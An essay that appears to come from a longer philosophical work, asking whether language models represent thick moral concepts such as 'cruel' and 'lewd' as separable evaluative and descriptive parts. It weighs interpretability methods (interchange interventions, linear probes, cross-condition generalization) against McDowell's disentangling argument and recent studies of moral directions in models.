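A network might pass the test in both directions and still not have separate components. One reason is that swapping can create vectors that never occur in ordinary use. Interchange interventions are supposed to reduce this danger because, as Huang and colleagues point out, they set a part to a value it takes for some input, whereas most conceivable interventions set a representation to a value that no input would produce. But this holds only for each part separately. The valence part comes from one passage and the remainder from another, so their sum may be a vector that no passage would produce.

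Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional diagram. Suppose the base vector is (−1, 0), the source vector is (1, 0), and we swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The base's part along that direction is (−0.5, −0.5) and the source's is (0.5, 0.5). Replacing the base's part with the source's adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1), which is at right angles to both original vectors. If ordinary inputs only produce vectors on the horizontal axis, the network has never processed a vector like this one.

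Separabilists can reply that the test is meant to use unusual combinations, since they claim that evaluation and description can be separated, not that people often separate them. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a network's response to a strange vector reveals how it normally works. A better reply is to check whether the vector is unusual for the network. A researcher can collect passages whose narrators admire torture, record their activation vectors, and see whether the swapped vectors lie among them and lead to the same answers. If there are too few such passages to compare, passing the test shows only how the network behaves in a state it rarely or never enters.

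### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues describe a more specific way a strange vector can produce a pass. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the first number is 1 for good acts and −1 for bad ones, but has no effect on later layers. The second number is 0 for every ordinary input, but if it were 1, the model's output would be that the chronicler approved. Swapping along the diagonal changes the base from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the evaluative answer changes from bad to good. The network never uses this direction to evaluate anything, but the changed answer makes it look like the network's valence variable.

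The diagonal combines two directions, each of which has half of what the test requires. The horizontal one is "disconnected", because it differs between good and bad inputs but has no effect on the output. The vertical one is "dormant", because it could affect the output but is the same for both kinds of input. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{illusory}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\mathbf{v}_{\text{disconnected}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dormant}}\right).$$

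Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". DAS found a direction inside one of the model's processing blocks that seemed to encode the position of the names. But according to earlier work tracing how the model does this task, that block contributes almost nothing to it. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions are probably common inside these blocks, because the matrix that passes on a block's results discards many directions, which leaves many disconnected ones for DAS to use.

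Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed to how those experiments trained and evaluated their directions. Still, they accept that the examples have helped the field.

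Even if the definition is too broad, the danger it describes is avoidable. Makelov and colleagues don't reject swapping directions in general. They consider the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, less prone to the illusion. They found a direction there for the position of the names and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's mechanism. Researchers usually look for valence in the residual stream too.

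We can test whether a direction is illusory by removing its disconnected part. If it is, only the dormant part is left, and swapping along that does nothing because the base and the source don't differ along it. In the example, swapping along (0, 1) leaves the base at (−1, 0). If the network really uses a direction, swapping along it should still change the answer after we remove whatever later layers ignore. A valence direction found by the difference of means is partly protected from this illusion, because good and bad examples don't differ along a dormant direction and so the difference between their averages has no component there. DAS lacks this protection because it looks for whatever direction changes the answer.

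### When any map will do

Faced with a failure like the one with the carry, a researcher might allow more complicated ways of dividing up the activations. Instead of swapping parts along straight directions, one can first apply a reversible nonlinear function to the whole vector, swap some of the transformed numbers, and then transform the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that with no limit on this function the test becomes trivial. They prove that it can match a network to any algorithm for the task that the network performs, provided that five assumptions hold:

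- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No two inputs lead to the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the steps of the algorithm to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

None of these seems very demanding for a large language model. The second matters most because it means each input produces distinct activations. A flexible enough function can then work like a lookup table, mapping each swapped combination to some activation that happens to give the required answer.

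Network B shows how this could happen. When we put good valence into the condemned torture in the ordinary way, we get (1, 2), and B's descriptive answer falls to 0. But the activation (−2, 1), which none of the four acts produces, would give the answer 2. A suitably contorted function could make the swap produce that activation instead. B's descriptive answer would then stay the same when the valence changed, even though B itself has not changed and still can't distinguish a praised torture from a praised taunt.

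The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". They tested whether language models with 31 to 410 million parameters follow an algorithm that first records the order of the names. With a nonlinear function, swaps matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also tested a small network on deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike. With random weights and their most complex function, accuracy was over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

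Passing the causal test is then no better evidence for separability than the linear split, because an unrestricted function can make almost any network pass. Such a function could also produce a pass for inseparabilism. Suppose a model correctly answers both evaluative and descriptive questions about cruel acts. One algorithm for this task works out the valence and the pain separately. Another assigns each act to a single undivided category and looks up both answers from that category. By the theorem, the model implements both algorithms.

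A pass is therefore evidence of separate components only if something limits the function. Most researchers allow only linear functions, which can fail, as the example of the carry shows. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the results with linear functions followed the largest model's real abilities quite closely, approaching a perfect match only when its training was complete. But even linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that the functions had partly learned the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results but say they can't formally justify preferring them. If a model represented the description in "cruel" nonlinearly, a linear test would miss it, while a nonlinear test might appear to find it even if it wasn't there.

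### Does the theorem make the test worthless?

Geiger and colleagues think we can accept the theorem without giving up on causal tests. They place it in a line of "triviality" arguments in philosophy, which includes Putnam's 1988 argument against simple accounts of when a physical system carries out a computation. The usual response was to require that the system have the right causal structure. Sutter and colleagues have in effect shown that this requirement isn't enough.

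Even so, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements any algorithm that some function matches to it, because we can use the function, however contorted, to work out how to manipulate the network and what will happen when we do. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. We normally see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want an explanation that lets us predict what it will do in other cases or after further training.

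In their example, a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike. If the child does this by comparing the members of each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to cope with a pair of arrows too. This explanation is good if that prediction comes true. A function that merely pairs observed activations with the right answers supports no prediction about arrows.

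Some of Sutter and colleagues' results support this defence. When they fitted a function on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. However, their functions did succeed on new sentences with familiar names, so how much a test on new cases shows depends on how much those cases differ from the old ones.

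The defence also gives a reason to prefer linear functions, though it does not require them. Later layers can easily read linearly encoded information, so a linear function is more likely to pick out something the network uses. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that has a causal role and a nonlinear representation. However, small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, and the right limits on which functions to allow may differ between kinds of system.

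On this view, someone who claims that a model separates the evaluation in "cruel" from the description should fix the function using some acts, then use it to predict the results of swaps on others. A rival who thinks the concept is undivided can do the same with the other algorithm. The model implements both algorithms in the minimal sense, but one may predict new cases better than the other.

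## Does the remainder carry over to new cases?

Someone who understands a description can apply it to things they have never met before. John McDowell relied on this in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) to challenge non-cognitivists who divide moral concepts into a description and an attitude. He imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who tries to predict which new actions its members will apply their word for it to. The outsider does this "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration" (quoted in Blomberg 2007, *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*). For "lewd", the outsider would note which dances and jokes the prudes call lewd, but never consider what might bother them.

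The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out McDowell's "disentangling" argument roughly as follows:

1. If a thick concept divides into an evaluation and a description with the same extension as the concept, an outsider could learn what the word applies to without grasping its evaluative point.
2. No outsider could learn this.
3. So the concept does not divide in this way.

The claim that no outsider could succeed rests mostly on examples. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes one from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't. Like Putnam, Little thinks we can't say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Kirchin adds that refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it may be cruel, but kind if the aim is to protect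 her teeth, and that sharing it may be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings. Since we can keep adding such details, a list of past cases may not help an outsider much with the next one.

Hare thought the outsider could apply the concept to new cases. He imagined a man who doesn't value kindness but can recognise the qualities that other people call kind. He believed this man could easily predict that people would also call someone with slightly different qualities kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a descriptive sense for the man to extend, which is the point in dispute. Also, Hare's man only fails to share the community's approval, whereas McDowell's outsider doesn't even try to understand it.

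Williams accepted that an observer could anticipate how a community uses a word without sharing the community's values, provided the observer grasped the word's evaluative point in imagination. Blomberg finds it unclear what this grasp is, if not sharing the evaluation or knowing a matching description. This affects what we can learn from language models, which are trained on many texts by people who condemn lewdness, explain the condemnation or make fun of it. If a model applies "lewd" correctly to new cases, McDowell's defenders can say that it has picked up the evaluative point from those texts and so isn't an outsider.

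### Descriptive Equivalence and shapelessness

McDowell's conclusion rules out only a division in which the description has the same extension as the thick concept. Inseparabilism follows from this only if separabilists are committed to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Descriptive Equivalence. This is the thesis that for every thick concept, someone has or could acquire a purely non-evaluative description that has the same extension and can be understood independently of the concept.

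Many separabilists, including Elstein and Hurka, reject Descriptive Equivalence, so they can accept McDowell's argument and remain separabilists. Roberts is an inseparabilist, but in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) she too concludes that the disentangling argument fails as a general case against dividing thick concepts. She points out that McDowell's remarks were about evaluation in general, including thin concepts such as good.

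A separabilist who does accept Descriptive Equivalence needn't claim that the matching description is part of the word's meaning. "Water" and "H₂O" apply to the same stuff, but chemists had to discover this. Someone might similarly discover a neutral description that fits all and only cruel acts, though no competent speaker could have given it. To rule this out, inseparabilists appeal to shapelessness. This is the thesis that no non-evaluative similarity unites the things an evaluative concept applies to, whether or not the similarity is part of the concept's meaning.

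Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone openly defend is that shapelessness may be true for all we know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that reflection on moral concepts is probably not enough to settle whether it is true, because there could be a pattern that the concepts don't reveal.

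Väyrynen also doubts that shapelessness, if true, would have much to do with evaluation. It seems just as hard to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" isn't an evaluative word. Biologists' terms for body structures may be shapeless too, since a structure can develop normally even when some of the genes or cells behind it change. So if an outsider failed to learn "cruel", we would want to know whether the same outsider could learn "painful" before blaming the evaluation in cruelty.

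### Do finite learners need a pattern?

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral concepts can't be shapeless. They begin by noting that descriptive information changes our verdicts. For example, we hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life, and change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgement.

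Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument from learning. People learn a concept from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to new ones. On their view, the best explanation is that the examples have something in common which the learner has picked up, even if it is enormously complicated. It may be a disjunction. For example, every game might have at least one of three features, though no single feature belongs to them all. If cruel acts share a non-evaluative pattern of this kind, an outsider could in principle learn it too.

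Tsu, who defends the possibility of shapelessness, collects four answers:

- Jay Garfield argues that people could only learn a pattern that was fairly short and clear. If there were one, someone should have been able to state it by now.
- Jonathan Dancy appeals to Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. People take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than a robin, which suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like, not what all birds share.
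- John Horty explains competence with a concept as a grasp of default rules that have exceptions. We expect a bird to fly until we learn that it is a penguin.
- On a view drawn from McDowell, what unites the cases is how people in a community respond to them. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. People in China may recognise this as filial piety, while a foreigner could watch many such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not see why they count as pious.

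Garfield's answer is much weaker now that neural networks learn to recognise faces and handwriting from patterns that nobody can write down. Prototypes and defaults seem to explain how people apply a concept without a feature common to every case, but they don't help McDowell much. If the typical features are non-evaluative, an outsider could learn them, and the exceptions too. Blomberg reports that Dancy also cited neural networks as evidence that a natural creature could master a shapeless concept. But a network computes its answers from its input. If one learned to pick out cruel acts from neutral descriptions, the trained network would itself be a rule that an outsider could follow, which would help Jackson, Pettit and Smith more than Dancy.

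The answer drawn from McDowell is harder to dismiss. It explains how members of a community agree on new cases without assuming any pattern in the acts themselves, and why an outsider who ignores their responses would go wrong. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that words apply because of how things are, so it would be incredible if people consistently applied one word to a jumble of unrelated acts. Tsu answers that people consistently apply "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in chemistry and structure. This example shows that the things a word applies to need not form a single natural kind, but it doesn't show that outsiders can't learn the word, since anyone can learn to identify both minerals.

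Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge offer a similar argument about moral judgement as a whole. They think a person could judge new situations reliably only if a finite number of considerations mattered, and mattered in regular ways. One reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that real moral skill is more limited and can fail in entirely new circumstances. If so, failing on some new cases doesn't prove that a person or a network lacks the concept.

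### Testing the description at the other valence

McDowell's outsider has to work out what the thick word applies to. Separabilists who reject Descriptive Equivalence don't expect the description to settle that, so it would be unfair to test the remainder in a network this way. A fairer test is whether the description itself carries over from bad acts to good ones. For "lewd", a researcher could proceed as follows:

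1. Collect passages about performances, some by writers who disapprove and some by writers who approve. In each group, the performer undresses in front of the audience in half the passages and not in the other half.
2. Record the activation vectors and subtract the valence part from each.
3. Using only the disapproving passages, fit a linear probe on the remainders that predicts whether the performer undressed.
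4. Test the probe on disapproving passages it hasn't seen, and then on the approving ones.
5. Repeat the procedure in the opposite direction, from approving passages to disapproving ones.

The test on unseen disapproving passages shows how well the probe does when the valence stays the same. If the probe fails there too, its failure on the approving passages is little evidence that the change in valence caused the failure.

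A very simple network shows how different the two results can be. Let v be 1 if the writer approves and −1 if not, and let d be 1 if the performer undressed and −1 if not. Suppose the network represents each passage as the pair (v, v × d). The averages for approving and disapproving passages differ only in the first number, so subtracting the valence part leaves v × d. Among disapproving passages this equals −d, so the probe learns to recover d by reversing the sign.

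| Passage | Vector (v, v × d) | Remainder | Probe's answer | Truth (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproving, undressed | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disapproving, did not undress | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Approving, undressed | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Approving, did not undress | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The probe scores 100% on the disapproving passages and 0% on the approving ones. If the network had used the code (v, d), the remainder would have been d, and the same procedure would have given 100% on both.

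The remainder in the first code resembles "grue", a colour word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Tsu's version, "grue" applies to things that look green if examined up to today, and to things that look blue if examined later. Everything examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well. Likewise, the disapproving passages fit both "she undressed" and "she undressed if the writer disapproves, and didn't if the writer approves". Only the approving passages can show which of these the probe has learned.

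### Scores between zero and 100 percent

Accuracy on the other valence can also fall to 50%. This may mean that the remainder carries no information about undressing in approving passages, or that some valence has survived in the remainder and shifted all the values in one direction. Suppose the remainder is d + 3v. In disapproving passages it is −2 if the performer undressed and −4 if not, so the probe's threshold is −3. In approving passages the values are 4 and 2. Both are above the threshold, so the probe labels every approving passage "undressed".

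The values are still in the right order, however. A researcher can check this by taking one approving passage of each kind and asking which gets the higher score:

| Remainder | Accuracy, disapproving | Accuracy, approving | Pairs in the right order, approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| d + 3v | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| v × d | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With d + 3v, valence only distorts the answer, as it did in the earlier network whose answer was d − v. This result favors separabilism much more than the last row does, although neither probe is useful on approving passages without adjustment.

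### Holding out a combination

If passages of some kind are scarce, a researcher may prefer to train on three of the four combinations and test on the one left out, say approving passages about a performer who undressed. A linear probe gives each vector a score f, a weighted sum plus a constant, and answers "undressed" if the score is positive. For any such probe,

$$f(1,1) = f(-1,1) + f(1,-1) - f(-1,-1).$$

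In the code (v, v × d), the vectors (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both stand for performers who did not undress, and (−1, −1) stands for one who did. A probe that classifies all three correctly gives the first two negative scores and the third a positive score. It must then give a negative score to (1, 1), the combination it wasn't trained on, which is wrong because that vector stands for a performer who did undress.

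In the code (v, d), a probe can get the new combination right, but it may not. The score d − v − 1 is correct for all three training combinations and wrong for the fourth. In the training passages, the writer disapproved of every performer who undressed, so disapproval counts as evidence of undressing in this score. Subtracting the valence part first prevents the error here, because only d is left. In a real network, some valence may remain after the subtraction and affect the probe's score.

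In the code (v, d), changing d from −1 to 1 moves the vector by (0, 2) in both approving and disapproving passages. In (v, v × d), the same change moves it by (0, 2) in approving passages and (0, −2) in disapproving ones. A linear probe can carry over to new combinations only to the extent that the movements in the two kinds of passage point the same way.

Even a complete failure to carry over would not prove that the network lacks a neutral description. A later layer can recover d at both valences from the code (v, v × d) by computing |v + v × d| − 1, which takes only two ReLU units. The network could then answer neutral questions correctly, but only by using the valence, so the remainder alone would not be the description. Success would not prove that the network uses what the probe finds, either. A probe for pain would carry over perfectly in the earlier network B, which can't use the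 information about praised acts.

### Cross-condition generalization

Neuroscientists use the same test on brain recordings. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) train a probe on some kinds of trial and measure its accuracy on the others, which they call "cross-condition generalization performance". They say a group of neurons represents a variable "in an abstract format" when this accuracy is significantly higher than it would be if the activity patterns for the different kinds of trial were arranged at random.

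Two monkeys were trained to respond to four images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without any signal, and later they changed back. The monkeys did badly on the first image after a change. But on average they did better than chance the first time they saw each of the other three under the new rules, which suggests that they had learned the two sets of rules as wholes.

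Four images and two sets of rules made eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The researchers tested a linear probe on all 35 divisions, using 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. In the ordinary test, they trained the probe on some trials from every condition and tested it on other trials from the same conditions. In the cross-condition test, they left some conditions out of training and tested the probe on those. For example, they might train it to tell the two sets of rules apart on rewarded trials and then test it on unrewarded ones. They averaged the results over all the ways of choosing which conditions to leave out.

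The two tests could give very different results. Using activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex just after an image appeared, a probe identified which rules were in force with about 90% accuracy in the ordinary test, but did no better than chance on conditions left out of its training. For the anterior cingulate cortex shortly before the image appeared, accuracy was about 90% in the ordinary test and about 80% on left-out conditions. The ordinary test alone therefore couldn't have shown that the representation of the rules carried over to new conditions in one area but not the other.

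Bernardi and colleagues also compared trials the monkeys got right with trials they got wrong. Cross-condition accuracy for the rules was 7 to 11 percentage points lower on the wrong trials, depending on the area. Ordinary accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower. That difference was not significant, but the estimates were much noisier, so the data don't rule out a real drop. The comparison therefore doesn't show that only the ability to generalize matters for behaviour.

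They then trained an artificial network on images of the digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. In the last hidden layer, linear probes could learn nearly all of the 35 possible divisions of the digits almost perfectly. Only the two divisions the network had been trained to report, odd or even and large or small, carried over to unseen digits significantly better than in a random arrangement.

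If language models behave similarly, a description will carry over to new cases when the model has had to track it in both approving and disapproving text in order to predict what comes next. This is likely for sexual display, because an admiring review of a striptease is as likely as a disapproving one to go on to mention what the dancer took off. A description of torture is less likely to carry over, because so few writers approve of torture.

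The individual neurons in the monkeys rarely responded to only one variable, so a variable can carry over without having neurons of its own. Recordings from people support this. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded hippocampal neurons while people used a joystick to chase virtual prey. Single neurons responded to a mixture of the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, and to the player's gaze, but they found that the geometry of the whole group's activity still allowed generalization across position and gaze. Finding neurons in a language model that respond to both valence and description would therefore not be evidence for inseparabilism.

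### Ethical probes in language models

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether linear probes for moral judgement transfer between kinds of scenario in six language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate sets of scenarios for deontology (rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They turned every scenario into a choice between two answers, trained a probe on one set and tested it on the other four.

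When trained and tested on the same set, the probes in Llama-3.3-70B reached 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Transfer between sets was uneven. A probe trained on deontology classified 67% of the virtue scenarios correctly, but one trained on commonsense morality got only 51% on justice, close to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't represent ethics along a single good-or-bad dimension, because a probe that had found such a dimension should work about equally well on every set.

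Later checks by the same researchers weaken this conclusion. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new versions were only weakly correlated. The probes had evidently relied in part on the wording of the benchmark's templates. Steering a model along the probes' directions changed whether it preferred the answer labelled A or B, but did not make its moral judgements more accurate.

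Xu and colleagues still regard the uneven transfer as a robust finding, because they think probes that had picked up surface cues would have transferred uniformly. That doesn't seem right, since the cues can differ from one set of scenarios to another. A probe that relies on the phrasing of the commonsense scenarios should do well on sets with similar phrasing and badly on the rest, even if the model has a single good-or-bad dimension that the probe missed.

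The probes also remained very confident when they were wrong. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the ethical frameworks share features inside the model. But a linear probe's confidence depends only on how far a vector lies from the probe's boundary, so unfamiliar wording could also cause confident errors by moving a vector far onto the wrong side.

These experiments did not vary valence and description independently, so they can't show whether the description in a thick concept carries over to new cases. They do show how a test of "lewd" could go wrong. If the disapproving passages came from newspaper columns and the approving ones from dance reviews, a probe might fail on the reviews because of their genre. The researcher would need approving and disapproving examples from both genres, and should reword the passages to check that the probe's output stays the same.

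### What else a probe might be following

A surface cue can also make a probe pass. If the word "undressed" appears in every passage about a performer who undresses and in no others, a probe that detects the word will score 100% at both valences. Rewording the passages helps here too, as does adding some that contain the word but in which nobody undresses, such as "she had planned to get undressed but changed her mind".

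A less obvious cue is the strength of the writer's feeling. Writers who condemn cruelty usually condemn torture more strongly than teasing, so a probe for pain could rank disapproving passages by how strong the condemnation is. On approving passages, this probe will rank the acts in the wrong order if the writers admire the torture more than the teasing. But if they admire both and have some reservations about the torture, the torture will again have the more negative valence, and the probe will rank the acts correctly without representing pain. Subtracting the valence part should reduce this problem, but the remainder can still contain some valence. A researcher could therefore compare acts that involve different amounts of pain but that readers rate as equally good or bad.

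The labels may also reflect the labellers' own evaluations. Suppose someone inflicts pain for its own sake in 40% of the condemned acts and 40% of the praised ones, but the labellers are more willing to say so about acts they condemn, and mark 60% of the condemned acts and 20% of the praised ones. A probe that detects only condemnation will then agree with the labels on 60% of the condemned acts and 80% of the praised ones, or 70% overall. Training on condemned and praised acts separately removes this advantage, but the labels are still wrong, and a probe that had found the true description would score lower for disagreeing with them. Asking about specific events, such as whether the king stopped when his captive begged him to, leaves less room for the labellers' own attitudes.

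Evaluation is harder to remove from the text that trained the model. The people who wrote about cruelty mostly disapproved of it, and their disapproval probably influenced which details they thought worth reporting. A model's "description" of cruel acts may therefore consist of whatever people who condemn cruelty tend to notice. If so, the description could carry over perfectly to praised acts even though nobody would have arrived at it without the evaluation. This may not trouble separabilists, since how people come to have a concept is a different question from what its parts are. McDowell's defenders would say they expected the description to depend on the evaluation in this way.

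A closer imitation of McDowell's outsider would be a network trained only on neutral reports of what people did, with labels for some of the acts that a community calls lewd. If it could extend the word correctly to unfamiliar kinds of act, that would be evidence against the claim that no outsider could. If it couldn't, the researcher should train an identical network on the same number of examples of a non-evaluative word, such as "painful" or "game". The first network's failure would support McDowell only if the second network did clearly better.

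## What have experiments on evaluation in language models found?

Nobody seems to have run these tests on thick terms inside a language model. The experiments on thick terms have studied people. *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* examines how easily speakers can cancel a thick term's evaluation, for example by saying "what he did was cruel, but I don't mean that it was bad". The evaluation was only slightly easier to cancel than content the word strictly entails, and the difficulty depended on whether the term was positive or negative. *Thickness is more than affective valence* compares thick terms such as "courageous" and "tasty" with descriptive ones such as "Italian" and "green", to test whether the psychological effects of thick terms reduce to known dimensions of meaning. Both studies concern words and the people who use them, so they can't show how a network represents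 what the words mean.

Researchers studying the internals of language models have compared, for example, moral with grammatical goodness, or one ethical theory with another, so their results bear only indirectly on thick concepts such as "cruel" and "lewd". But they apply geometric, causal and functional criteria to evaluation in real networks, and the same network can meet one criterion and fail another.

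### The remainder in a moral dilemma

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson asks whether a model's representation of a moral dilemma consists of its representations of the two concerns in conflict. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, so care conflicts with authority. The study uses six concerns, which are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory on which moral judgement draws on several distinct sources.

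The probe for each concern distinguishes sentences about it from matched neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson trained 15 more probes, one for each pair of concerns, to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences. The directions **a** and **b** for two concerns span a plane, and the "membership" of a dilemma direction **w** (of length one) is the share of its squared length that lies in that plane:

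$$S = \lVert \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{span}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})}\,\mathbf{w} \rVert^2.$$

In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, membership (the share of a dilemma direction's squared length that lies in the plane spanned by its two concerns) averaged 0.118 at the layer where each dilemma direction fitted its plane best. The average was 0.044 for planes spanned by two concerns that the dilemma didn't involve. Dilemma directions therefore overlap somewhat with the directions for their concerns, but about 88% of their squared length lies outside the plane, and adding the directions for the other four concerns explains very little more.

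Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder may represent the conflict itself, or may reflect the difference in style between the dilemmas, which were short narratives, and the sentences about single concerns, which were plain statements. The evidence for style is that the 15 dilemma directions form a group apart from the six single-concern directions, but the two groups mix once all 21 are projected into the space that the six span. However, this projection discards the remainder whatever it contains, so the groups could mix in the same way if the remainder represented conflict.

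Some of the remainder may also be noise, because each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs of texts in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Other results in the same paper show how much a direction can change when the concept stays the same. Two methods of estimating the direction for a single concern produced directions with cosines of about 0.7, so they shared only about half of their squared length. In a larger model, directions for the same concern from two different sets of texts had cosines between 0.07 and 0.21, so they shared at most about 4% of their squared length. One of those sets had only five texts per concern, which probably explains part of the difference. If two directions for care can differ this much, a remainder of 88% is weak evidence of a further concept.

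The remainder is real, but its content is unknown, which is why the argument about "cruel" fails. The evidence so far is geometric. Reblitz-Richardson also removed and added the directions for single concerns, and the model's continuations changed. But these checks did not test random directions for comparison, and the paper treats them as preliminary.

The six moral directions also share something, since their average cosine was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties such as tense and topic. This shared part may be moral, or it may be the emotional charge that moral sentences tend to have. Telling these apart would require emotional sentences without moral content, which the study didn't include.

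*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* takes a more favourable view of separability. The researchers computed directions for five moral concerns in 14 models and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern. When they steered the models along these directions, answers related to each concern shifted predictably. They conclude that moral concepts in these models are "partly disentangled", and take the separate directions as support for theories on which morality has several distinct sources, against theories that reduce it to harm.

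The steering results are better evidence of separateness than the geometry is. But like a high Cause score, they support it only to the extent that steering leaves answers about the other concerns unchanged. Later experiments show that directions that are easy to tell apart can also contribute to a single judgement.

### Immoral sentences and bad grammar

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models keep moral goodness apart from other kinds of goodness. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. One set runs from "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" to "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". A second collection of 68 sentences includes a background object of varying price, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a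 nurse's wrist. Morality therefore varies independently of grammaticality in the first collection and of price in the second.

People's ratings of morality and grammar were nearly uncorrelated (0.05), while those from Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

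The influence ran from morality to grammar and price, and not the other way:

| Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of | Correlation with people's moral ratings | Correlation with people's grammar ratings | Correlation with actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Grammar | 0.45 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Price | 0.73 | not tested | 0.30 |

When the model was asked what an object was worth, its answers followed the morality of the deed more closely than the logarithm of the object's price.

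The correlation was still 0.40 when Cho and colleagues chose versions that the model found about equally probable at each level of grammar, which suggests that the model doesn't simply give low marks to any unusual sentence. Models that had only learned to predict text showed the same overlap in their activations as models further trained to follow instructions, so instruction training is probably not the cause. Entanglement isn't inevitable, since the closed models they tested didn't confuse morality with grammar, although morality did affect the price estimates of some smaller ones, such as GPT-5.4 nano.

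The question about price resembles the neutral question in the test for "cruel", because it asks for a description while the valence changes. Asking it is a behavioural test of isolation. To add a causal test, Cho and colleagues computed a morality direction from 48 descriptions of good deeds and 48 of bad ones, and intervened on it while the model gave its ratings. Ordinary ablation didn't reliably disrupt the model's moral ratings, so they subtracted the part of each activation vector **x** along the morality direction **u** (of length one) twice:

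$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - 2(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}.$$

This "double ablation" reverses the moral part instead of removing it, so a vector that pointed towards good now points equally far towards bad. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. At some of these layers, the model's grammar ratings came closer to people's. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

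Cho and colleagues conclude that moral information had been interfering with the other judgements, which seems right. But repairing those judgements doesn't show that they had found all of it. If the model's moral ratings had depended only on this direction, reversing it should have reversed the ratings and produced a strongly negative correlation, but the correlation was still 0.68. Some moral information must have been elsewhere, or later layers must have recomputed it from the words.

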